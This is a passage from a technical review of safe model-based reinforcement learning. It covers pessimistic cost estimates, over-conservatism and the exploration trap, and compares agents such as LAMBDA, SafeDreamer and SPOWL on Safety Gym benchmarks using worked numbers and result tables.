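Prior knowledge of the cost function would help with the walkway. If the designer can write down which states are unsafe, the agent needs no recorded accidents to recognise them. It might then learn to satisfy its constraints entirely from imagined accidents, according to As and colleagues. SafeDreamer uses a known cost function when it calculates cost from reconstructed sensor readings. The world model must still predict the relevant part of the state, because a rule about walkways doesn't help if the model fails to predict the walkway.

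*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) has a language model write a deliberately cautious cost function for the task. The method then simulates short continuations of the recorded data and uses that function to assign their costs. In tests on 17 tasks with between 10% and 100% of the available unsafe data, it was substantially safer than FISOR, an existing offline method, when unsafe data were scarce. With all the unsafe data, it was still safer but earned less reward. The language model can leave dangers out of the cost function it writes.

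If nobody can specify the danger in advance, the agent can treat every situation as unsafe until it has evidence that it is safe. After n independent steps without an accident, a standard 95% upper limit on the risk per step is about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 2.5%, the average risk allowed by a budget of 25 per 1,000 steps, takes about 120 safe steps in the same kind of situation, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. The agent avoids situations it treats as unsafe, so this evidence has to come from a safe seed, a human driver or experience in similar situations.

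## The price of pessimism: lost reward and blocked learning

An agent that treats situations as unsafe until it has evidence will turn down some that are perfectly safe. Researchers call such an agent over-conservative, but the word covers three different problems. Here they are with invented numbers for a robot with a budget of 0.10. Each estimate is a predicted cost plus an uncertainty, and every predicted cost happens to be correct:

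| Problem | Estimates | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Loose bound | Slow route: 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. Fast route: 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11 | Takes the slow route for as long as the 0.02 remains |
| Empty set | Slow route: 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. Fast route: 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14 | Has no route that it may take |
| Exploration trap | Slow route: 0.06 + 0 = 0.06. New route: 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 | Takes the slow route forever and learns nothing about the new one |

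A loose bound reduces the robot's reward even where the robot has plenty of data. If the uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the episode count and equals 0.02 after 1,000 episodes, the fast route becomes available after 4,000. A route with a true cost of 0.099 would take 400,000 episodes, and one with a true cost of exactly 0.10 would never qualify. Wendl and colleagues rule out this last case by assuming that the best safe policy has a cost strictly below the budget. The loss of reward is permanent if the measured uncertainty stops shrinking, for example because it includes randomness in the environment. It can also last for a whole training run if the penalty weight is too large, as with the simulated running robot that used only 73% of its budget under a fixed weight of 1.

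An empty set is more serious, because the planning problem then has no solution. OptPess-LP, the tabular algorithm of Liu and colleagues, handles this by using only its safe seed until the seed's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. This can take a very long time. In the media player problem described earlier, the seed costs 1 and the budget is 5, so the midpoint is 3 and the penalties over an episode must total less than 2. OptPess-LP adds a penalty of (1 + H|S|)√(Z/n) to the cost of each step, where n is the number of visits and Z is a logarithm, about 33 here. With H = 10 steps and |S| = 21 states, the penalty is 211 × √(33/n) per step. The total falls below 2 only after about 36 million episodes, even if the seed takes the same path every time. Bura and colleagues implemented the algorithm and found that its total loss of reward grew linearly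 with the number of episodes for a long time.

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, which needs no safe seed, subtracts a safety margin from the budget. For the media player, the margin exceeds the budget for about the first seven billion episodes. The algorithm can still choose a policy because it puts the tightened budget into a Lagrangian instead of enforcing it strictly.

### The exploration trap

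In the last row of the table, the new route is the safer of the two. The robot excludes it because its estimate of 0.15 is over the budget of 0.10, so the robot never collects data there. The estimate stays at 0.15 however many episodes the robot spends on the slow route, unless those episodes also provide information about the new one.

How much information they carry depends on the model. Suppose the robot models the costs of its routes with a Gaussian process, and let ρ be the correlation between the costs of two routes in that model. Unlimited data on one route then multiplies the uncertainty about the other by √(1 − ρ²). The uncertainty of 0.10 has to fall by half, which requires a correlation of at least 0.87. With a correlation of 0.5, it would never fall below 0.087.

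Routes in between can help. Let the robot start with a known safe route, and let a halfway route and a new route lie 0.5 and 1 units away from it. The correlation between two routes is exp(−distance²/2), and the predicted cost of both unfamiliar routes is 0.05:

| Data so far | Estimate for the halfway route | Estimate for the new route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Plenty on the safe route | 0.097 | 0.130 |
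| Plenty on the safe and halfway routes | 0.050 | 0.080 |

Now suppose that the safe route earns a reward of 10, the halfway route 8 and the new route 20, and that the robot knows these rewards. If it always chooses the permitted route with the highest reward, it never takes the halfway route, so it never gets permission for the new one. If it instead explores the most uncertain permitted route, as ActSafe does in its exploration stage, it takes the halfway route first and can then earn 20 on the new one.

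Pessimism, a principle from offline learning, can block learning when an agent uses it online. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that offline algorithms lower their value estimates where data are scarce and so avoid those regions, even if the true value there is high. An offline agent couldn't have collected more data anyway, but an online agent that avoids those regions also misses data that might have shown its caution to be unnecessary.

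### What ActSafe's experiments measured

The pendulum experiment of As and colleagues gives the cleanest measurement of the reward lost to pessimism, because it changes little else. The task was to swing the pendulum upright. The cost was the amount by which its angular speed exceeded 6, and the budget was zero. With Gaussian process models, ActSafe incurred no cost during learning but ended with less reward than its unsafe variant, which used only the mean model and did incur costs. OPAX, which explored without any safety constraint, also incurred costs and ended with more reward than ActSafe.

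The experiment doesn't show which of the three problems caused the difference in reward. ActSafe may have collected less useful data, or its final plan may have kept an unnecessary margin below the speed limit. The other agents may also have earned some of their extra reward by exceeding the limit, and that part of the difference would come from the constraint rather than from pessimism.

Using camera images as input, As and colleagues compared ActSafe with LAMBDA, SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag and Constrained Policy Optimization on three Safety Gym tasks, with the Point robot and ten random seeds. ActSafe earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA but had a much lower safety cost. On the four-legged Doggo, the gap in reward was moderate. The Doggo tests left out the pushing task because the comparison agents all failed at it.

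This gap is harder to interpret than the one on the pendulum because LAMBDA is also pessimistic and the two agents enforce the constraint differently. When ActSafe used LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian instead of the log barrier, it earned slightly more reward but exceeded the budget during learning. At least part of the lost reward therefore comes from how ActSafe enforces the constraint.

Another set of experiments tested exploration. Safety Gym normally rewards the robot for any progress toward its target. In the sparse version of the goal task, the robot is rewarded for progress only when it is close to the goal, and in the button task it earns nothing until it is almost touching the button. On all three sparse tasks, ActSafe earned far more reward than a greedy agent, which collected data only in pursuit of reward. ActSafe exceeded the budget once.

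This supports exploring for information, but it is weak evidence for the trap. An agent with no safety constraint can also fail when rewards are sparse, because it never finds any. To isolate the trap, an experiment would need an agent that knows where the reward is and fails only because its cost estimate keeps it away. As and colleagues argue that such cases exist, but these tasks don't distinguish them from ordinary failures to explore.

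In one task, the safer method also learned faster. A cart had to swing up a pole and stay near the centre of its track, with a sparse reward, a penalty for large actions and a safety budget of 100 per 1,000 steps. ActSafe found a good policy after 1 million exploration steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million and broke the constraint along the way. As and colleagues explain that ActSafe reached the rewarding states sooner because it searched a smaller region. Pessimism helped here because the reward lay inside the safe region, whereas in the exploration trap it lies outside the region that the agent can certify as safe.

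### Remedies and what they require

An adaptive penalty can end all three problems without any new knowledge about the excluded policies. For example, the robot from the first table could start with a penalty weight κ of 1 and, after each episode, lower it by 0.1 times the gap between the budget of 0.10 and its real cost. The slow route costs 0.06, so each episode lowers κ by 0.004. After 125 episodes, κ is 0.5 and the estimate for the new route is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, which is within the budget, so the robot may take it. But the robot could then also take a route with the same estimate and a true cost of 0.14, which is over the budget. This method requires a budget above zero and a tolerance for occasional violations.

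An agent can explore without losing the safety guarantee by targeting uncertainty inside the safe set. To reach a good policy this way, it needs a chain of permitted policies leading there and an uncertainty estimate that shows where data would help. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, which uses a related exploration method, lists the reliability of its epistemic uncertainty estimates as its major limitation.

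It also needs a suitable bonus for uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues derive a bonus for SOOPER with two parts, one for finding reward and one for enlarging the safe set. With the values that gave a pessimism weight of 5,940 in the earlier example, and a highest reward of 1 per step, the first part alone is 35,640 per unit of uncertainty. An uncertainty of 1 centimetre would then add a bonus of 356, and the agent would almost completely ignore its task. In practice, they tune the bonus. On the cart-pole task, the total loss of reward was lowest with a medium bonus, because the agent could not enlarge the safe set with a small one and explored too much with a large one. The size of the bonus mattered less in longer runs.

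A known safe policy solves the problem of the empty set because the agent always has a policy it is allowed to follow. It does not solve the exploration trap by itself, and OptPess-LP kept relying on its safe policy for a long time. SOOPER combines its safe policy with the uncertainty bonus. Wendl and colleagues tested it on PointGoal2 with three safe policies that differed in caution and starting reward. It came close to the best reward with all three without exceeding the budget, and it handed control to the safe policy less often as training went on. These results suggest that starting with a cautious policy need not permanently reduce reward.

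Obtaining such a policy requires either a simulator or data. For a remote-controlled race car, Wendl and colleagues trained one offline on 25,000 real transitions, roughly ten minutes of driving, with an uncertainty penalty on both reward and cost. SOOPER then improved on this policy while meeting the constraint in all five runs. The experiment still relied on prior knowledge, because the car had collected those transitions using an earlier policy from a simulator.

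*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* takes the opposite approach and lowers the cost estimate in a separate policy for collecting data. For the new route, the lowered estimate is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the agent would try it at once. A route with a predicted cost of 0.18 and the same uncertainty would also pass, with a lowered estimate of 0.08. This approach no longer blocks learning, but it removes any guarantee of safety while the agent collects data.

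### Averaging over plausible models

A more basic objection is that assuming the worst is the wrong response to uncertainty. An agent could instead treat the true environment as a random draw from the plausible models and aim for the best average result. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* makes this argument about reward, using an offline agent called NEUBAY.

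Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Its data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays the first machine. An agent trained on many plausible versions of the second machine learns to try it a few times and then settle on the better one. If this agent uses ten plays to test the second machine and always identifies the better one, its average payout per play is 0.47 when the second machine pays 20% of the time and 0.80 when it pays 80% of the time. The agent with the penalty averages 0.50 in both cases.

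This works only if the agent remembers what happened. In the LAMBDA paper, As and colleagues warn that simply maximising the average over sampled models does not use epistemic uncertainty to guide exploration. NEUBAY's policy has a memory that covers the whole episode, so during training it can learn that a test leads to more reward later.

NEUBAY trains 100 networks on the dataset and uses one, picked at random, for the whole of each simulated trajectory. Simulation stops when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the data, which typically allows hundreds of steps. Without a penalty, the critic tends to overestimate reward. NEUBAY limits the effect of this error with long trajectories instead of a penalty, because more simulated steps reduce the weight of the critic's estimate in the total reward. With γ = 0.99, the estimate's weight is 95% after 5 steps and 8% after 256.

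The researchers tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It was competitive with cautious methods on the simulated running and walking tasks, but far behind the best of them in the mazes:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and walking | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running and walking | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand (Adroit) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
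| Mazes (AntMaze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For the hand and the mazes, the last column covers only model-based methods. NEUBAY set a new best score on 7 datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. It did best where the data came from poor policies or covered a moderately wide range of situations. It was among the best methods on only 3 of the 15 datasets that came from decent policies but had narrow coverage.

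An ablation added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY's reward and left everything else unchanged:

| Penalty weight | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and walking | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL running and walking | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |

A heavy penalty clearly lowered the average score, but on some datasets a penalty helped a great deal. For a hopping robot with medium-quality data, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty weight differed between datasets. The comparison also favours the version without a penalty, because the researchers had tuned the other settings for that version. They tuned them by measuring performance in the true environment, which a designer worried about accidents could not do.

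### Does the argument carry over to cost?

Averaging would free an agent from the exploration trap, because uncertainty alone would no longer raise the estimate. The unsafe variant in ActSafe's pendulum experiment planned with the mean model rather than averaging the costs that different models predict, so its result does not refute averaging. In the earlier example of the unvisited corner, the expected cost was 0.001 under the mean model and 0.996 in the worst case. Averaging the costs under the five networks gives 0.20, because the robot is inside the hazard under one network's prediction. Averaging therefore partly accounts for missing knowledge. The LAMBDA ablation is more relevant evidence against averaging, which generally made the policies less safe there, though that agent's policy was not trained to test its surroundings and adapt.

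The main difficulty is deciding whether the budget limits the average cost across possible environments or the cost in the actual one. Suppose a company has 100 warehouses that look the same in its data. A fast policy incurs a safety cost of 5 in 90 of them and 150 in the 10 with slippery floors. The average is 19.5, which is within a budget of 25, but the cost in the slippery warehouses is six times the budget. An operator who cares about the total number of accidents across all sites might accept this. But the constraint in a CMDP applies to the actual environment, so the policy violates it in each slippery warehouse.

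Memory narrows the gap. If the robot notices the slippery floor and switches to a careful policy, its cost there might be 60 instead of 150, and the average over all warehouses would fall to 10.5. But it still has to slide before it can notice, and 60 is over budget. An agent whose memory covers only one episode, like NEUBAY, would repeat the test in every episode. A failed test on a slot machine loses a few payouts, but under a cost constraint the test itself can be the accident that the constraint is supposed to prevent.

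There is some theory for averaging under a cost constraint. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) assumes that the agent knows the rewards and costs, and that the unknown transition probabilities are drawn from a known prior. The total amount by which its algorithm exceeds the budget, averaged over this prior, stays below a constant however many episodes it runs. This average is not zero, and the total can be larger in a particular environment.

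Another option, between the average and the worst case, is to optimise the average over the worst k% of plausible models. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes earlier methods that do this, and trains agents that adapt as they learn while guarding against both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If the company applied the budget of 25 to the worst k% of its warehouses, the fast policy without memory would pass only if k were at least 73, while the version that switches to a careful policy would pass with k as low as 28. The choice of k depends on how much harm is acceptable in an unlucky warehouse.

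The NEUBAY paper suggests restoring the uncertainty penalty in safety-critical domains and does not claim that its argument settles the matter for safety. None of its 33 datasets has a separate cost or a budget.

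## What the safety benchmarks show: data needed, violations in training and final performance

On Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, agents with a learned model need far fewer environment steps than model-free agents, and the best finish training with more reward and less cost. It is less clear that they incur less cost during training, partly because papers usually report cost per step rather than total cost.

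### Steps needed to meet the budget

As and colleagues ran LAMBDA on the six tasks of SG6, a standard subset of Safety Gym. The agent trained for 1 million steps on PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and CarGoal1 and for 2 million on the other three. Its final policy met the cost budget of 25 on all six. The model-free baselines trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million on DoggoGoal1, and each exceeded the budget on at least two tasks: Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) on all six, PPO-Lagrangian on two, and TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to a forerunner of PPO, on three.

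To compare rewards across tasks, As and colleagues divide each agent's reward by that of PPO trained without any constraint. A score of 1 therefore means as much reward as an agent that ignores safety. Here are the results, with PPO's own reward worked out from LAMBDA's scores:

| Task | PPO's reward | LAMBDA | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 17.5 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
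| PointGoal2 | 14.7 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| CarGoal1 | 13.0 | 1.28 | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| PointPush1 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| PointButton1 | 18.7 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 1.1 | 5.40 | −0.72 | −1.26 | −0.89 |
| Average of all six | – | 1.53 | 0.70 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Average without DoggoGoal1 | – | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

DoggoGoal1 accounts for 59% of the total behind LAMBDA's average normalized score of 1.53. PPO hardly learned that task, so dividing LAMBDA's reward of 5.9 by PPO's 1.1 gives LAMBDA a normalized score of 5.40. Without DoggoGoal1, LAMBDA's average is below CPO's.

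CPO's average has a similar weakness, because PPO earned only 1.5 on PointPush1. Excluding both tasks, LAMBDA averages 0.89 and CPO 0.82. Under Ray and colleagues' ranking rule, CPO still ranks below LAMBDA on every task because it exceeded the budget. LAMBDA earned more than PPO-Lagrangian on all six tasks, including the four where both agents met the budget.

The DoggoGoal1 result is still impressive because LAMBDA learned to walk from camera images alone, without joint-angle readings, while all three constrained baselines ended with negative rewards.

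### Violations during training

LAMBDA had a slightly worse cost rate (cost per training step) than two of the baselines. Relative to unconstrained PPO, its average cost rate was 0.466, compared with 0.399 for TRPO-Lagrangian, 0.407 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.642 for CPO. LAMBDA's rate was higher than TRPO-Lagrangian's on four of the six tasks.

LAMBDA also exceeded the cost budget of 25 for much of its training. Its average cost per 1,000 training steps was between 34 and 46 on every task except PointPush1, where it hardly learned to push the box. Only the final policies met the budget, with costs between 9 and 23.

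Any reduction in total violations therefore comes from needing fewer steps. On PointGoal1, LAMBDA had a cost rate of 0.034, or 34,000 unsafe steps in its million steps of training. The normalised scores imply a rate of 0.0285 for TRPO-Lagrangian, which would be 285,000 unsafe steps over 10 million. Its final reward was about half of LAMBDA's.

The paper is unclear about when As and colleagues measured the baselines' rates. The main text gives 1 or 2 million steps for all methods, but an appendix gives 10 or 100 million for the baselines. If the rate of 0.0285 covers only the first million steps, TRPO-Lagrangian had 28,500 unsafe steps by then, fewer than LAMBDA. TRPO-Lagrangian's final cost on this task was just above 25 per episode, so nine million more steps at that cost would have added about 225,000 unsafe steps.

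If the goal is a working policy as early as possible, the relevant comparison is LAMBDA's 34,000 unsafe steps against roughly 250,000 to 285,000. If both robots had to operate for 10 million steps, LAMBDA's final policy would add about 101,000 unsafe steps, for a total of 135,000, and its advantage would shrink from at least sevenfold to about twofold.

Giving every agent the same number of steps avoids the problem, because the cost rates are then proportional to the totals. Latyshev and colleagues did this in their tests of SPOWL, with 5 million steps and sensor readings instead of images for all agents. Averaging their results over the five tasks with the Point and Car robots gives:

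| Agent | Final reward | Final cost | Unsafe steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | 20.1 | 2.9 | 90,000 |
| SafeDreamer | 7.3 | 3.6 | 74,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, budget 2 | 3.1 | 26.8 | 135,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, budget 25 | 8.6 | 28.3 | 194,000 |
| CPO, budget 25 | 9.5 | 26.2 | 154,000 |
| CVPO, budget 25 | 11.6 | 31.9 | 158,000 |
| TD-MPC2, no constraint | 28.8 | 84.0 | 429,000 |

CVPO is a model-free agent that can reuse old data. SPOWL, which is model-based, had fewer unsafe steps than any model-free agent on each of the five tasks, both in total and per step. Still, 90,000 unsafe steps are a lot for an agent whose final policy has only three per episode. Latyshev and colleagues name violations early in training as a limitation of SPOWL.

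TD-MPC2, the unconstrained agent on which SPOWL is based, did the most harm. It also plans with a learned model, which makes it better at earning reward, but its objective doesn't include safety, so it quickly learned to drive through hazards.

Final scores can leave out almost all of the harm done during training. On DoggoGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 2 took about 125,000 unsafe steps during training but ended with a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, which on their own would suggest a harmless robot that learned nothing.

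Few agents aim to stay within budget throughout training. SOOPER did so on PointGoal1, starting from a known safe policy. ActSafe enforced its budget only after a warm-up period.

### Reward and cost of the final policies

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five image tasks, with 2 million steps and five runs per task. The variant that trains its policy in imagination earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, it also matched the reward of DreamerV3, which has no constraint. In a harder setting from Safety-Gymnasium, a race track seen through a camera, safety reduced the reward. SafeDreamer had a reward of 25.3 and a cost of 0.4, compared with 32.2 and 56.4 for DreamerV3.

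SafeDreamer's variants did well on different tasks. On PointButton1, where obstacles move, planning at every step earned more reward than the trained policy, perhaps because the planner could react to the obstacles. On PointPush1, the quickest way to move the box is for the robot to wedge its head into a gap in the box's side. The trained policy learned to do this, but the planners had difficulty finding the method, probably because they searched only a limited number of short action sequences.

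SafeDreamer did much worse in SPOWL's tests. On PointGoal1 it ended with a reward of 12.0 and a cost of 10.3, while CPO, CVPO and PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 25 all earned higher rewards. On DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1 it learned almost nothing, with rewards of 1.1 and 0.2.

Latyshev and colleagues' table does not support their statement that model-free agents learned these two tasks while SafeDreamer stagnated. On DoggoGoal1, every model-free agent had a reward of 0. On AntGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 25 reached 5.1 and CVPO reached 4.3, while the others had rewards near zero. SPOWL reached 19.0 on DoggoGoal1 and 38.9 on AntGoal1. SafeDreamer failed on AntGoal1 because its code needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the task can end sooner, so it could not begin collecting data.

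The reward lost to the constraint also varies between tasks. SPOWL earned 2% less reward than the unconstrained TD-MPC2 on PointGoal1, 50% less on PointGoal2 and 70% less on PointButton1.

Jayant and Bhatnagar's *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* presents an earlier model-based agent, MBPPO-Lagrangian, which trains a PPO-Lagrangian policy on data simulated by an ensemble of eight networks. Huang and colleagues tested it on two tasks with sensor readings. Its reward stopped rising once its cost had fallen to a fairly low level, and SafeDreamer achieved higher reward and lower cost. SafeDreamer used a single world model, so having more networks did not by itself make the better agent.

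The most consistent evidence for model-based agents comes from PointGoal2, the version of the goal task with many hazards, because several groups have tested it. One of them is Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, who trained eleven model-free agents for 20 million steps each. Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires every policy update to achieve a fixed share of the largest cost reduction possible in that update, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. These are the results from the different papers:

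| Agent | Input | Steps | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | Images | 1 million | 13.3 | 9.1 |
| SPOWL | Sensor readings | 5 million | 13.7 | 4.8 |
| PIGDreamer | Images, plus simulator data in training | 4 million | 11.6 | 1.3 |
| SafeDreamer, in SPOWL's tests | Sensor readings | 5 million | 5.2 | 0 |
| CVPO, in SPOWL's tests | Sensor readings | 5 million | 2.0 | 22.6 |
| SB-TRPO | Sensor readings | 20 million | 2.4 | 18 |

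No model-free agent with a final cost below 25 earned a reward above 2.4 in any of these papers. The tests differed, since LAMBDA ran on the older Safety Gym and Wagner and colleagues aimed for zero cost, which may have reduced their rewards. But a fivefold gap is too large for these differences alone to explain.

### Different budgets and settings

LAMBDA met its budget in its developers' tests but not in tests by other researchers. In the PIGDreamer paper, Huang and colleagues (a different team from SafeDreamer's) report that LAMBDA matched their agent's reward but did not ensure safety, and that it found no practical policy for PointButton1. Safe SLAC, which uses its model only to infer the latent state, did worse. It failed on PointPush1 and RacecarGoal1, the goal task with a race car, and often broke the constraint. But its developers, Hogewind and colleagues, found that it often earned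 more reward than competing methods while meeting the constraint.

The main difference is probably the budget, which the later comparisons lowered from 25 to 2 for both agents. They also made each action last four simulator steps instead of two. They kept LAMBDA's original starting values for the Lagrange multiplier and the penalty, although As and colleagues advise tuning these first for a new safety task. Hogewind and colleagues found on DoggoGoal1 that Safe SLAC's results also depend on a multiplier setting, its learning rate. SafeDreamer's 94.3% advantage is therefore over a version of LAMBDA tuned for a different limit.

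A lower budget also reduces reward. Lowering SafeDreamer's budget on PointGoal1 brought the cost closer to zero but tended to reduce the reward. In SPOWL's tests, lowering PPO-Lagrangian's budget from 25 to 2 reduced the average reward from 8.6 to 3.1, but the final cost only from 28.3 to 26.8. Wagner and colleagues raised the budget from 0 to 15, which made their baselines less safe on the easier tasks with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, the baselines gained a modest amount of reward.

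The PIGDreamer paper directly compares agents with different cost budgets. Averaged over four tasks, PIGDreamer has a reward of 14.5 and a cost of 6.0, while CPO, the model-free agent with the highest reward, has 11.3 and 28.3. But PIGDreamer had a budget of 2 and the others 25, so the difference in cost is partly due to the budgets. PIGDreamer also exceeded its own budget on three of the four tasks, with a cost of 12.5 on PointButton1.

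Other tables in the same paper give different scores for PIGDreamer. On RacecarGoal1, its reward is 18.2 in one table, 11.4 in another and 11.0 in a third, with respective costs of 6.8, 0.8 and 1.2. These differences are larger than many of the gaps between methods.

### Images, lidar and extra information

LAMBDA learned from camera images, while its model-free baselines received Safety Gym's simulated lidar, which detects objects even when others are in the way. On the pushing task, for example, the box could hide the goal from LAMBDA's camera but not from the lidar. The lidar gave the baselines an advantage, so the comparison if anything understates LAMBDA's lead in data efficiency.

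Other choices favour agents with models. In SafeDreamer's tests, every image-based agent had a rear camera as well as a front one, to help the planners. For the tasks with sensor readings, Huang and colleagues reformatted the readings to make them easier for a model to learn, as earlier model-based work had done. PIGDreamer, unlike any of the model-free agents, had the simulator's own record of the scene during training.

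The newest benchmark, *CRAX* (2026), tests the same agents on sensor readings, first-person images and images from above, which helps separate the effect of the input from the effect of the algorithm. All its baselines are model-free, and most build on PPO. PPO-Lagrangian met the budget of 25 most often, and on the two harder levels it was the only baseline to meet every budget, but it failed on PointGoal2 in the LAMBDA and SPOWL papers. The environments differ, but a poor score for PPO-Lagrangian in one paper may be due more to that paper's settings than to a weakness of model-free learning.

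### Few runs and uncounted steps

As and colleagues trained LAMBDA with five random seeds and evaluated it on ten episodes at a time. Its six final costs are all multiples of 0.1, as averages over ten episodes would be, so each probably comes from only ten episodes. If the cost of one episode has a standard deviation of 30, the average of ten has a standard error of 9.5. In that case, the measured cost of 23.1 on CarGoal1 is weak evidence that the expected cost is below 25.

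The PIGDreamer results come from three runs per task. In SPOWL's tests, SafeDreamer's cost on PointPush1 was 7.3 with a spread of 10.4, so the cost of another run could be near zero or well above the average.

LAMBDA and SafeDreamer calculate the cost rate from training episodes only, so it leaves out unsafe steps during evaluation, when a real robot could cause just as much damage. Each evaluation takes 10,000 steps, about 110 of which would be unsafe at LAMBDA's final cost on PointGoal1. A count may also leave out warm-up steps. In SafeDreamer's tests, Safe SLAC had 60,000 of these, or 3% of a 2-million-step run. If a robot was unsafe on 5% of them, a count that started after the warm-up would miss 3,000 unsafe steps.

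### Standing still and the average cost

SafeDreamer points out that every episode starts in a safe place, so a robot on these tasks can usually avoid all cost by not moving. A low cost therefore means little without a reasonable reward. The paper adds that many earlier algorithms could not learn even to stay still, or needed a lot of training to do so.

Wagner and colleagues' results on PointGoal2 confirm this. CPO ended with a reward of −1.5, worse than standing still, and still had an unsafe step in 14% of its episodes. Wagner and colleagues also report two measures to prevent agents from scoring well by doing nothing. The safety probability is the share of episodes without a violation. The safe reward is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

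An average cost within the budget can include episodes far above it. SB-TRPO had an average cost of 18 on PointGoal2, below the usual budget of 25, but 32% of its episodes contained a violation, so those episodes had an average cost of about 56. Whether frequent brief violations are worse than rare long ones depends on the hazard, since a light touch can break a vase, while other hazards do more harm the longer contact lasts. Safety Gym counts both kinds of violation in the same unit, so the designer must decide which matters.

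### Computation

Model-based agents save steps by doing more computation per step. In the PIGDreamer paper's timings on a single graphics card, 2 million training iterations took 33 hours for LAMBDA, 28 for SafeDreamer and 34 for PIGDreamer. The paper lists an average of 17.7 hours for Safe SLAC, but its times for the five tasks average 22.

On a real robot, this trade-off is often worthwhile. The Doggo robot would need almost three hours to take a million steps, and any unsafe step could cause damage. For LAMBDA, As and colleagues found that the bottleneck was computing network updates, which took about half a second each.

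In a simulator, steps are easy to collect and accidents are harmless, so the case for a learned world model is weaker. Wagner and colleagues could run 20 million steps per agent, and a critic-free version of SB-TRPO cut computation by more than a factor of ten. *CRAX* makes model-free training faster still by simulating many environments in parallel.

### Separating pessimism from the model

Unlike its model-free baselines, LAMBDA has a world model, trains its policy on imagined experience, and uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. Its lead could come from any of these differences. When As and colleagues kept the world model but replaced the trained policy with the short-horizon planner of Liu and colleagues, the agent did considerably worse, which shows that the way it uses the model matters a great deal. LAMBDA typically turned on the spot until the goal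 came into view. The planner apparently failed to search for the goal because it had no critic to estimate value beyond its horizon.

SafeDreamer's final policies show that an agent can reach almost zero cost on these tasks without a penalty for model uncertainty, at least after 2 million steps. SPOWL comes closest to testing pessimism directly on Safety-Gymnasium. It compared using the highest critic prediction with using the average, keeping the world model fixed, and the results were mixed. However, this tests pessimism about long-run cost, not about the dynamics. LAMBDA's ablation removed optimism and pessimism together, so it can't separate their effects. ActSafe's pendulum experiment and the race car experiment by Vignola and colleagues isolate the effect of pessimism better, but they used other tasks.

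No published result on these benchmarks isolates the effect of a pessimistic dynamics model. Isolating it would take four agents with the same budget, inputs and number of steps. Two would use a learned dynamics model and two would not, and one agent in each pair would use a pessimistic cost estimate. The pessimistic model-free agent could use the conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues. The experiment would have to report unsafe steps from the start of training, because after millions of steps the model's uncertainty may be too small for pessimism to make a difference.
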